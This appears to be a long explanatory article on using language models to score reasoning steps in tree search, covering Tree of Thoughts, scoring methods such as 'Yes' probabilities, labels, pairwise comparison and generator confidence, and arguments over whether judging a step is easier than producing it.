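# Language models as step evaluators in tree search: judging reasoning steps versus generating them

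## Tree search over reasoning steps and the model's two jobs in it

In tree search over reasoning steps, a program keeps several unfinished solutions to a problem, has a large language model propose next steps and score the results, and continues from the results with the best scores. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon explored problem solving as search in the 1950s, and the chess computer Deep Blue later searched with scoring rules that its programmers had written. A general-purpose language model can both propose the steps and score the results, so nobody has to write rules for the problem at hand.

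A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on everything before it. If it has to answer a hard arithmetic puzzle immediately, it has only a few tokens to get the answer right. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps first, which helps on many arithmetic and logical tasks. But a chain follows a single line of reasoning. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that the model commits to each step once it has written it, and an early error often carries through to the final answer.

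If each reasoning step is right with probability 0.95 and a chain never recovers from an error, every step is right in about 60% of ten-step chains and 36% of twenty-step chains. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) models chains that can recover. At each step, a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability δ, and one that is off track recovers with probability γ. In the long run, the chain is on track a fraction γ/(δ + γ) of the time. If δ is 0.05, that fraction is zero without recovery and 80% when γ is 0.2.

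A tree lets the program recover from a bad step even when the model cannot correct itself. Each node is a partial solution, consisting of the problem and the steps taken so far. The model can propose several next steps from any node, and each starts a branch. If one branch doesn't lead to a solution, the program can continue from another that doesn't include the bad step.

### Generator, evaluator and search rule

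*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known form of this arrangement. Its "thoughts" are steps, and the user has to decide how large a step should be. A single token is too small to judge, and a whole book is too large for the model to produce several good and different versions. In the paper's experiments, a step was a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a short writing plan.

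The generator, the model that proposes next steps, can answer the same prompt several times independently or list several options in one reply. Yao and colleagues prefer the list when steps are short, because listing lets the model avoid repeating itself. Sharon is warier of lists, since models trained to suit human preferences tend to fall back on a few likely options.

The evaluator scores the resulting partial solutions. Earlier search programs used either hand-written scoring rules or, like the Go program AlphaGo, a scoring model trained for the task. Yao and colleagues instead used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to score them, with a different prompt for each. Many later systems likewise use a prompt alone to turn an instruction-tuned model, a language model trained further to follow written instructions, into an evaluator. In Yao and colleagues' view, the scores "only need to be approximately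 helpful for decision making".

The search rule is an ordinary program that stores the tree, chooses which node to extend, and determines when to abandon a branch or end the search. The model has no memory of the tree, so every call has to include the entire partial solution.

Sharon separates out one more component, the goal test, which determines whether a finished solution is correct. This matters because a task can have a perfect test for finished answers but no dependable test for unfinished ones. Many of the twelve implementations of tree search with language models that Sharon tabulated had an exact goal test, such as running a program or evaluating an expression. None calculated scores for unfinished solutions from an explicit model of the task. Any such scores came from a learned model, which can be wrong.

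### Ways of choosing among answers and branches

Two common methods sample several complete answers instead of searching a tree. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. It needs no evaluator, but it works only when several samples can give the same answer, so it suits numerical problems but not essays. Re-ranking, or best-of-N, returns the answer that the evaluator scores highest.

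In both cases the model finishes every answer before any comparison begins. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with methods that use scores for unfinished solutions to decide where to direct further computation. Beam search, the simplest of these, extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the best-scored few after each step. It never returns to a discarded solution, so if it discards every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, later computation cannot recover that answer.

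Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, so it can leave a branch whose scores are falling and return to one it had passed over. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends or looks hopeless, then backs up to the last point with an untried alternative.

Monte Carlo tree search learns about branches by trying them. It records how often it has taken each step and how well things turned out, and updates those records after every attempt. A standard version chooses the step *a* from partial solution *z* that maximises

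$$Q(z,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(z)}{n(z,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the estimated value of the step so far, *n*(*z*) counts visits to the partial solution, *n*(*z*,*a*) counts the times the search has taken that step from it, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried, so a poor first impression does not rule a branch out for good. The value estimates may come from an evaluator or from rollouts, in which the model completes a partial solution to the end so that a check can be run on the finished version.

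A process reward model is an evaluator trained specifically to score individual steps, using examples with a verdict on each step. It can serve as the evaluator in any of the tree searches above. Its training data is expensive to collect, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that such data is hard to generate automatically outside narrow fields such as mathematics.

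### A worked example: the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Yao and colleagues use the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the same puzzle as a tree with three candidate steps at each level. Each step combines two numbers and replaces them with the result, so a solution takes three steps.

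Suppose the generator proposes three first steps and a beam search keeps two partial solutions per level. The evaluator labels each step "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The table shows labels that a reasonably good evaluator might give.

| Level | Proposed step | Numbers left | Label | Search rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | keep |
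| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | keep |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | prune |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | keep |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | prune |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure | keep |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible | prune |

The evaluator labels 4, 4, 10 "sure" because it looks a short way ahead and finds that (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. For 6, 9, 13, an evaluator that tries 6 + 9 + 13 = 28 and 13 + 9 − 6 = 16 finds no solution but has no reason to rule the state out, so it answers "maybe". That label is too cautious, since 6 × (13 − 9) is also 24, but it does no harm if the beam keeps two states. Wrongly labeling 10, 13, 13 "sure" could do more damage. No arithmetic on those numbers gives 24, so a search with a beam of one could lose the puzzle at the first step.

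The two states kept at the second level both contain the numbers 4 and 6, reached by different sequences of steps. The last step is 4 × 6 = 24, which gives the solution (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The goal test takes one line of arithmetic.

Yao and colleagues ran a larger version of this search in May 2023. They used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks its games by how long people take to solve them. The search kept five partial solutions per level, and GPT-4 labelled every candidate three times. Most of the model calls in such a design are for scoring. If each of the five partial solutions leads to eight proposals, one level takes five calls to generate the proposals and 120 to score them.

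GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles when it answered directly, 4.0% with a chain of thought, and 9.0% by majority vote over 100 chains. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one partial solution per level and 74% when it kept five. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, was 49% for 100 chains, so even a perfect judge of finished answers would have solved far fewer puzzles than the tree search that kept five. Early mistakes may explain this, since the error analysis found that about 60% of the chains could no longer reach a solution after the first step, which is just the first three words, such as "4 + 9".

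The game suits tree search, though. Its trees are only three steps deep, and many dead ends are easy to spot because the remaining numbers are too big or too small. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, tree search solved 19% of the games. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that GPT-4 already handled well, a simple version of the method raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%.

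The crossword experiment is less often cited but more informative about the evaluator. It used depth-first search on 20 five-by-five puzzles and abandoned a position whenever GPT-4 judged that one of the remaining clues had become impossible to fill. The search got 60% of the words right, against 20% for a variant without backtracking. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct positions because they contained rare words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it took for a typo. Without pruning, the search reached the correct solutions to three puzzles it had missed before, but its overall share of correct words fell to 41.5%, so the evaluator was useful despite its mistakes.

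### Tree search after reasoning models

In 2023 GPT-4 needed an outside program to make it reconsider a step. Since then developers have trained reasoning models, often by reinforcement learning, to write long deliberations before they answer. Such a model can try one approach, drop it and begin another within a single reply. In the two-condition model above, it has a higher γ. But it still produces only one line of text, and Hariri and colleagues observe that recovery from an early misconception then depends on the model revising itself, because there is no other branch to switch to.

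A reasoning model can now solve most Game of 24 puzzles without tree search. Bhat and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a mid-sized open reasoning model, on a different set of these puzzles. It solved 96.1% when it checked its finished answers and retried up to four times, and 97.2% when small programs checked its reasoning as it worked and interrupted it when they found an error. Across their reasoning tasks, Tree of Thoughts with the same model used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single ordinary chain, and it scored only 51.9% on a code-writing benchmark.

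Models without this training still depend on the outside search, which adds time and cost. In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) repeated the 2023 experiment on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4o and solved 63%, or 66% after tuning the settings. A plain implementation took 13 minutes and about 30 US cents per puzzle. Running calls in parallel and reusing the results of repeated ones reduced this to 22 seconds and 16 cents.

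Researchers also continue to look for forms of search that use less computation. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24 with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. *TSLM* (2026) trains a model to write out a whole branching search as one text. On grid mazes larger than those in its training, the model succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts. This is an example of a wider practice that Wei and colleagues describe, in which developers use tree search to find good solutions and then train the next model on them. Search used this way affects a model even if nobody runs it when the model is in use.

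Wei and colleagues find search at the time of answering most useful where a program can check the finished answer, as in mathematics and coding. Studies of Monte Carlo tree search in those areas commonly report gains of 10 to 40% over taking the model's single most likely answer. Wei and colleagues see little benefit on short or easy problems, and usually only marginal gains in open-ended writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) nevertheless apply beam search to persuasive arguments, mainly to get varied drafts and to learn which rhetorical choices work. Their evaluator for this task is a language model with a written rubric, since no program can test whether an argument is good.

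A prompted evaluator is practical because it needs no labelled steps and no second model. People usually trust it because they believe that recognising a good step is easier than coming up with one. Is scoring in fact easier for a language model, and if so, is it easier by enough to justify the compute the search uses?

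## How a model's judgement is turned into a score for a step

The way the program asks for a score affects how hard a step is to score. A search rule needs numbers it can compare, while a language model produces text and a probability for every token it might write next. The program can take the score from the text, the probabilities or both.

A scoring method also needs a question for the model to answer. "Is this step correct?" tests validity, meaning whether the step is right given what came before it. "Can these numbers still make 24?" tests promise, meaning whether the partial solution can still lead to a correct answer. A valid step can leave no way to reach a correct answer, so the two questions may rank the same steps differently.

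| Method | What the model reads | What the program gets | Calls for N candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | the problem and the steps so far | one token's probability | N |
| Verbal label | the same | a word such as "sure" | N per round of labels |
| Written rating | the same, often with a rubric | an analysis and a number | N per round, with long replies |
| Pairwise comparison | two candidates | a preference | N(N − 1)/2 |
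| Vote | all N candidates | the model's favourite | 1 per vote |
| Change in value | the parent and the new step | a positive or negative number | N |
| Generator's probabilities | nothing more | numbers left over from generation | usually none |

### The probability of "Yes"

The prompt can end with a question that has a fixed set of answers. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The program uses the probability of "Yes" as the step's score, so two steps that would both get a "Yes" can have different scores, say 0.71 and 0.64. Jiang and colleagues trained their evaluator for the task, but the same method works with a model that has only been prompted.

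Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, built an early complete search around such a score. Their prompt shows a few examples of judged steps, with reasons, and then poses a multiple-choice question about the newest step. The score is the probability of option A, which stands for "correct":

$$C(s_t) = P(\text{A} \mid \text{prompt}, Q, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

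Here *Q* is the problem and *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the steps so far. The same model generates the steps, under a different prompt, and the search also uses the probability it gave each step when writing it. A chain of *T* steps scores

$$E = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})^{\lambda}\, C(s_t)^{1-\lambda}$$

Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to the probability of generating a step and the model's confidence that the step is correct. Because the step scores are multiplied, a single score near zero brings the whole chain's score close to zero.

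At each level the program samples several next steps for every partial solution in the beam. It then chooses which candidates to keep at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the method becomes ordinary beam search. The program can lower the temperature as the chain grows to limit how much randomness accumulates.

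With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this search solved 80.2% of GSM8K problems, against 72.0% for a single chain without search. Ranking by either half of the score alone did worse, at 74.5% and 77.1%. Search improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on solutions of fewer than seven steps and by 9.8 points on those of nine or more, as one would expect if the evaluator catches errors before they spread.

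However, the search used about 27,700 tokens per problem, which weakens the result, because a majority vote reached 80.4% with 7,400. A version that kept many chains and took a vote among them reached 85.5% but needed 550,000 tokens.

A fairer test used Llama-2 13B, a small open model, and gave the search and majority vote roughly equal token budgets. The search reached 46.1% on GSM8K, against 41.8% for majority vote, but trailed by 0.4 points on each of two sets of commonsense questions. Solutions to the commonsense questions are short, and the scores of right and wrong answers hardly differed, whereas in arithmetic they differed clearly.

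Individual cases suggest that the score also reflects style. One correct program got a low score, apparently because of a badly named variable, and hedges such as "it seems" tended to lower scores. A well-argued but wrong answer about the Norse goddess Freya got a high score. The method also needs token probabilities, which GPT-4 did not provide at the time.

### Labels and written ratings

A program with access only to the model's text output can ask the model to label a step. In the Game of 24 search, the labels are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The model can try a few sums before it gives a label, which it can't do if it must answer with only "Yes". The program then converts each label to a number and, if it asked several times, adds the numbers.

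The numbers assigned to the labels can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate gets "sure" once and "impossible" twice, and another gets "maybe" three times. If "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" count 1, 0.5 and 0, the second candidate wins by 1.5 to 1. If they count 20, 1 and 0, the first wins by 20 to 3. The model's judgements are the same in both cases, and the result changes only because the programmer gave "sure" more weight relative to "maybe".

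For a written rating, the prompt asks for an analysis followed by a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 10. The number should come last so that the model can base it on the analysis. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) includes such an evaluator in its library for searching over mathematical proofs. The evaluator shows the judging model the current goals, the step just applied and the goals already solved, asks for a score on a scale such as 0 to 20, and rescales that score to between 0 and 1.

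An analysis may take hundreds of tokens where a "Yes" takes one, and the model has to write one for every candidate. Scores can also tie. With three labels and forty candidates, many candidates must share a label, and the search rule has to choose among them by something unrelated to quality, such as the order in which they were generated. A longer scale helps less if the model keeps giving the same few numbers.

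### Finer scales, repeated ratings and separate criteria

The program can break most ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score. Suppose a model rates two candidates from 1 to 5. It assigns 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to 5 for the first candidate, and 90% to 4 and 10% to 5 for the second. It would most likely print "4" for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 4.1.

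Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, made this the basis of a general evaluator. For a scale with *G* possible scores, the value of a candidate is

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of a score token and φ(*v*) is the number it stands for. The prompt shows two attempts at a task, asks for an analysis and then for a score from 1 to 20 for each. The scale uses letters instead of digits, which lets the program read the probabilities of all twenty grades at one position in the text. The program averages *R* over repeated evaluations and over several criteria.

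Kwok and colleagues tested each part on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the evaluator. They measured how often the evaluator scored a successful attempt at a task above a failed one at the same task, which is a form of discrimination accuracy.

| What they varied | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens used | 1: 73.1% | 20: 77.5% |
| Repeated evaluations averaged | 1: 74.7% | 16: 77.4–77.5% |
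| Criteria | one: 75.2–76.4% | three: 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed no signs of failure. Repeating the evaluation reduces random variation but not any bias the repetitions share, so each additional repetition helps less. All of these improvements are a few points, measured on 200 attempts with one evaluator.

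The effect on ties was much larger. Ordinary ratings left 26.7% of comparisons tied after one evaluation and 5.5% after averaging sixteen. The expected score left no ties, and one evaluation using it was about as accurate as the average of sixteen ordinary ratings.

In one of their cases, two agents had each sped up a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same results. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, ordinary ratings put the careful attempt ahead 12 times and tied the two attempts the other 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale removed the ties, putting the careful attempt ahead 69 times and behind 31 times. On a twenty-point scale, they put it ahead 77 times and behind 23 times.

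Tossing a coin for each tie would have given about 56 right choices, so the finer score carries extra information. But a beam search that keeps two candidates would lose nothing from a tie, while a wrong ranking could make it discard the solution.

Kwok and colleagues mostly used these scores to choose among finished attempts. Choosing from five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, choosing among three models' attempts gave 78.2%, compared with an average of 76.1% and 84.4% for a perfect choice. The gains were about 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench.

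They also scored attempts in progress. The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. They read the result for successful runs as a sign that the score tracks progress, but a score that rises almost as steadily in failed runs gives a search little reason to abandon a branch. The level of the score may still help, since the failed run scored much lower throughout in the one example they plot.

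### Comparing candidates with each other

The program can also show the model two steps and ask which is better, instead of having it rate each step separately. The model then doesn't have to use a scale consistently, but comparing every pair among *N* candidates takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 calls. For the 40 candidates at one level of the Game of 24 search, that is 780 calls, compared with 120 to label each candidate three times.

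A knockout tournament among 40 steps needs only 39 comparisons. TREETHINK offers this method and scores each step by the round in which it was eliminated. The drawback is that the second-best step gets the lowest score if it meets the best one in the first round.

Kwok and colleagues use a compromise. They first compare each candidate with two others, then take the *k* leaders as "pivots" and compare every candidate with each pivot. For *N* candidates, this takes *N* + *k*(*N* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 40 candidates and four pivots.

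They turn the difference between two scores into a share of a win:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

Because the scores here run from 0 to 1, even the largest possible difference gives the better candidate only 0.73 of a win, so no single comparison can settle the ranking.

A model may also favour whichever candidate it reads first. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed, which doubles the number of model calls. In the opening round of the pivot method, the program arranges the candidates in a ring so that each appears once in first position and once in second. A consistent preference for one position then cancels out on average.

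Voting takes even less compute. The program lists all the candidates in one prompt, asks the model for the best one, repeats this a few times and uses each candidate's share of the votes as its score. The prompt is long, though, and the order of the candidates can affect the result here too.

Comparing candidate steps always produces a winner, even if every candidate is hopeless. This is a minor problem for beam search, which must keep something at each level anyway. It is more serious for best-first search, which compares steps from distant parts of the tree, and for Monte Carlo tree search, which averages values over many attempts. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues chose absolute scores for their search.

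### The change since the previous step

Absolute scores have a weakness of their own. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, argue that models judging their own work are too lenient and give high scores to mediocre steps. If every partial solution gets 8 out of 10, the scores are useless for choosing between them. Their evaluator therefore estimates how much the newest step has added. If *n* is the parent and *n′* the new partial solution,

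$$V(n') = \Phi(V(n) + \Delta)$$

where Δ is the model's estimate of the change and Φ keeps the result within a fixed range. The cost is one call per new step, as with an ordinary rating.

The resulting value also determines what the program does next. If the value is above a set threshold, the program prompts for a final answer. If the value is below the threshold but the step added something, the program continues down the same branch. If the step added nothing, the program prompts for a different approach.

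The choice of branch also depends on the remaining budget. The probability of extending a partial solution is proportional to its value raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the budget left. A partial solution valued at 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one valued at 0.4 when the full budget remains, and sixteen times as likely when a quarter remains.

Tests of this method used two open models on questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and at most five searches, the method answered 33.8% of questions exactly right. Majority vote over separate attempts got 19.4% with five searches and 33.4% with twenty.

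In a test with up to ten searches, a tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%, lower than the 26.8% for majority vote without a tree. Adding the step values raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%.

These results support scoring steps, but they do not show whether the change in value is a better score than an absolute rating, because the comparison was only between using the values and not using them. The change in value may not be better, because errors in Δ add up along a branch. An evaluator that overrates every step by 0.05 will be wrong by 0.5 after ten steps, unless the value reaches the limit of its range first. Leniency could then still bias the search, by favouring long branches.

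### Scores without a judging prompt

The generator has already assigned a probability to every token it wrote, and a program can use those numbers without asking for any judgement. Adding up the log-probabilities of a step's tokens gives the simplest score, but it favours short steps, since every extra token lowers the total. Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, in *Guided by Gut*, use the average instead. For a step of *m* tokens, the step confidence is

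$$\text{confidence}(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(\text{token}_l \mid \text{earlier text})\right)$$

The score also includes a small bonus for words that have not yet appeared, so that the search does not keep following the same idea.

Scoring steps by confidence takes very little compute. With a small mathematics model and 32 search paths, it solved 80.0% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, in about 0.2 minutes per problem. Using each of three trained process reward models instead solved between 80.7% and 82.0%, but took about 1.5 minutes per problem.

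Confidence measures how expected the text was, though, so an error can still score high. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, mean confidence was 0.97 on right answers and 0.95 on wrong ones. The gap was wider in a model with 7 billion parameters, at 0.96 and 0.82.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues therefore trained the models further, with a reward of 1 + *c*⁴ for a right answer and 1 − 10*c*⁴ for a wrong one, where *c* is the model's confidence. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.95 receives a reward of about −7. This training lowered the smaller model's confidence in wrong answers to 0.88.

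Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, rose from 54.5% to 58.9%, or little more than one extra problem out of 30. On a code-writing test, search guided by the untrained confidence did no better than a single chain (16.5% against 16.9%), while search guided by the trained confidence reached 20.1%.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, address a related problem, which is that stock phrases are probable whatever the question. They score a chain by its pointwise mutual information with the question, which measures how much more probable the question makes it. Each new step adds

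$$\log \frac{P(\text{new step} \mid \text{question and earlier steps})}{P(\text{new step} \mid \text{earlier steps alone})}$$

A step that is ten times as probable with the question as without it adds about 2.3 to the score, while a phrase that is equally probable either way adds nothing. The evaluator processes the steps once with the question and once without, but it writes no text.

Most steps add to a chain's total score, so long chains tend to score high. Dividing the total by the number of steps corrects for this, and doing so raised accuracy by about three points in both models tested.

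On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached 68.5% with this method in 64 seconds per question. A form of Monte Carlo tree search with 32 rollouts reached 65.3% in 816 seconds. Much of the advantage came from a final weighted vote among the best chains, since taking the highest-scoring chain instead gave 63.3%.

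Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use the generator's probabilities to decide where to search next. Their program always extends the partial solution with the lowest

$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{\text{depth}(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

where π(*s*) is the probability of the whole path to *s*. Suppose the first two branches have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, giving costs of 1.7 and 2.5. The program extends the first. If that leads to two continuations with a path probability of 0.3 each, they cost 6.7, so the program turns to the second branch before going deeper.

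The rule guarantees, for example, that if the sampled tree contains a finished solution at depth 4 with a path probability of 0.02, the search will reach a finished solution within 200 extensions. That solution may be incorrect.

On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, this search solved 70.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search guided by both the log-probability and a yes-or-no judgement. The two programs also differ in how they move through the tree, so the gap does not show that the judgements were useless. On a sorting task, where neither program used judgements, the new search still scored higher with one model (20% to 15%) and tied with another (47%).

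The method also requires the generator to sample steps independently, because when a model lists several options in one reply, the probability of each depends on those listed before it.

### Three steps ranked in different ways

In this example, the generator proposes three first steps for the problem "A coat costs £60 after a 25% discount. What did it cost before?" The answer is £80. The scores below are invented. The last column weights the two scores equally, following Xie and colleagues, by taking the square root of their product.

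| Candidate step | Step confidence | Probability of "Yes" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 60 is 15, so the old price was £75. | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| £60 is three quarters of the old price, so divide 60 by 0.75. | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Let *x* be the old price. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Step confidence ranks the wrong step first, because that step is a common mistake and reads smoothly. A search with a beam of one would therefore answer £75. The probability of "Yes" reverses the order and puts "Let *x* be the old price" first, a step that contains no error but hardly advances the solution. Only the combined score ranks the division first.

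Asking the model about the change in value would probably also rank the division above the definition of *x*. Pointwise mutual information might too, since the definition would suit almost any problem about prices.

All of the judging prompts depend on the evaluator detecting the flaw in the first step. The 0.20 in the table is based on the assumption that it does, even though the same model, as generator, gave that step the highest probability of the three.

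## Why judging a step may be easier than producing it

People often recognise a good answer more easily than they think of one, and many designers of tree searches expect the same of language models. Several arguments support that expectation, but they rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one may not support another.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish between verifying facts, computations and writing. A model can recognise a fact, such as the capital of France, instead of recalling it, and can check a solution to a computational problem instead of searching for one. It may also prefer the better version of a piece of writing without being able to write it. A reasoning step can involve any of these, but the usual argument that judging a step is easier is about computation.

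### Checking can take less work than finding

Checking a completed four-by-four Sudoku means looking for repeated numbers in its four rows, four columns and four boxes. Solving it may take trial and error, and on larger grids the work of solving grows much faster than the work of checking. More generally, a program can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the complexity class NP, but unless P equals NP, some of these problems can't be solved quickly by any program.

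*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference in difficulty to the amount of search involved. Anyone who can check an answer can also produce one by testing candidates until one passes, but that may take an enormous number of tests. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. The generator must find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while the evaluator only has to check that each deduction is valid.

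The advantage of judging depends on right answers being rare. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example where producing is easier. To produce two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure, it is enough to draw one with three lines and another with four, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure can be hard. The same can be true of single reasoning steps, because a generator can nearly always write some correct step, such as a restatement of the question, while an evaluator has to judge whatever step it receives.

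Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object to the argument from complexity theory. Complexity theory describes the work an algorithm must do, and a language model may not be running one. If it mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, they argue, the complexity of the task is largely irrelevant to its performance. One of their tasks was graph colouring, where a program can check an answer by comparing the colours at the two ends of every line. GPT-4 still rejected many valid solutions across the tasks.

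Sudoku is a fairly direct test of whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models solve 288 four-by-four puzzles and then judge their own answers, reasoning in writing both times. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it rated well raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The three smaller models, with up to 7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing.

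Yet most models in the study did gain from judging their own answers to school mathematics problems, where checking seems harder than in Sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in training, but few of Sudoku. If so, a model has to learn how to check an answer before it can benefit from doing so, even when the check is easy.

A model can learn to check solutions without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes training a small model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The model learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones but not to produce correct ones. However, it was trained on labelled pairs of routes, and a prompted evaluator has had no such training for its task.

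If checking takes less ability than solving, weaker models should trail stronger ones by less when judging than when solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) offers some support, finding that smaller open models came within about 10% of frontier models at judging proofs. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs. Random guessing scores 50% on that measure, so a 10% gap matters more than it would if guessing scored zero. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

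### Choosing from a short list

An evaluator in a tree search often has only a few candidates to compare. If one of four steps is correct, a random choice finds it 25% of the time, while random text would almost never form a correct step. Some of the apparent ease of judging therefore comes from the small number of options rather than from the evaluator's skill.

The list also provides information that the generator did not have. On basketball games from around 2013, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked directly. When shown a score to judge, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged one right and one wrong score, and its errors were independent, it would accept only the right score in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2%. Choosing at random in the remaining cases would bring the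 overall share of right choices to 84%. This gain depends on the right score already being on the list.

*Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022) describes Pangu, a system that answers questions by building queries for Freebase, a database with 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. A language model that writes such queries directly has to get the syntax right and use only relations that the database contains. In Pangu, a program builds candidate queries that meet both requirements, and the language model only scores how well each one fits the question.

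The search starts from an entity named in the question, such as the programming language Java. The program lists every valid query it can build from this entity in one step. The model scores the queries, and the program keeps the best few, runs them and uses the results to find valid extensions. The search ends when no extension scores higher than the best query so far.

Pangu, using BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, reached an F1 score of 79.9 on the GrailQA question set, against 78.7 for the best earlier system. F1 gives partial credit when the returned answers overlap with the correct ones. On GraphQ, which has little training data, Pangu beat the best earlier result by more than 16 points. It did slightly worse than the best systems on GrailQA questions that resembled the training data, but better on entirely new topics. Gu and colleagues think that learning to match questions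 with queries transfers better than learning to write queries.

Guaranteed valid queries do not fully explain Pangu's advantage. ArcaneQA, an earlier system, also restricts the model to valid queries, but it scored only 73.7 on GrailQA. When asked for software that belongs to two genres, it wrote a query that checked only one. ArcaneQA chooses one token at a time, and a wrong choice can spoil the rest of the query, whereas Pangu compares whole candidates. With the same model, however, Pangu took about twice as long as ArcaneQA and used about twice as much memory.

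Pangu is weaker evidence for prompted evaluators than its title suggests. Gu and colleagues trained BERT on correct queries before using it as a judge. They also tried Codex with only a prompt and a few examples, but scored each query by the probability that Codex would generate it, so Codex never gave an explicit judgement. With ten training examples to draw on, Codex reached an F1 of 56.3, which is a good result for so few examples but far below the trained models.

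In most tree searches over reasoning, the language model also proposes the steps, so the candidates may not include a good one. The wrong steps are likely to be plausible, because the model wrote them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, show how much plausibility matters by replacing a model's wrong answers to trivia questions with correct answers to unrelated questions. Picking the right answer then became much easier than producing it, a difference that had mostly been absent with the model's own wrong answers.

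### Right answers that are not the usual answer

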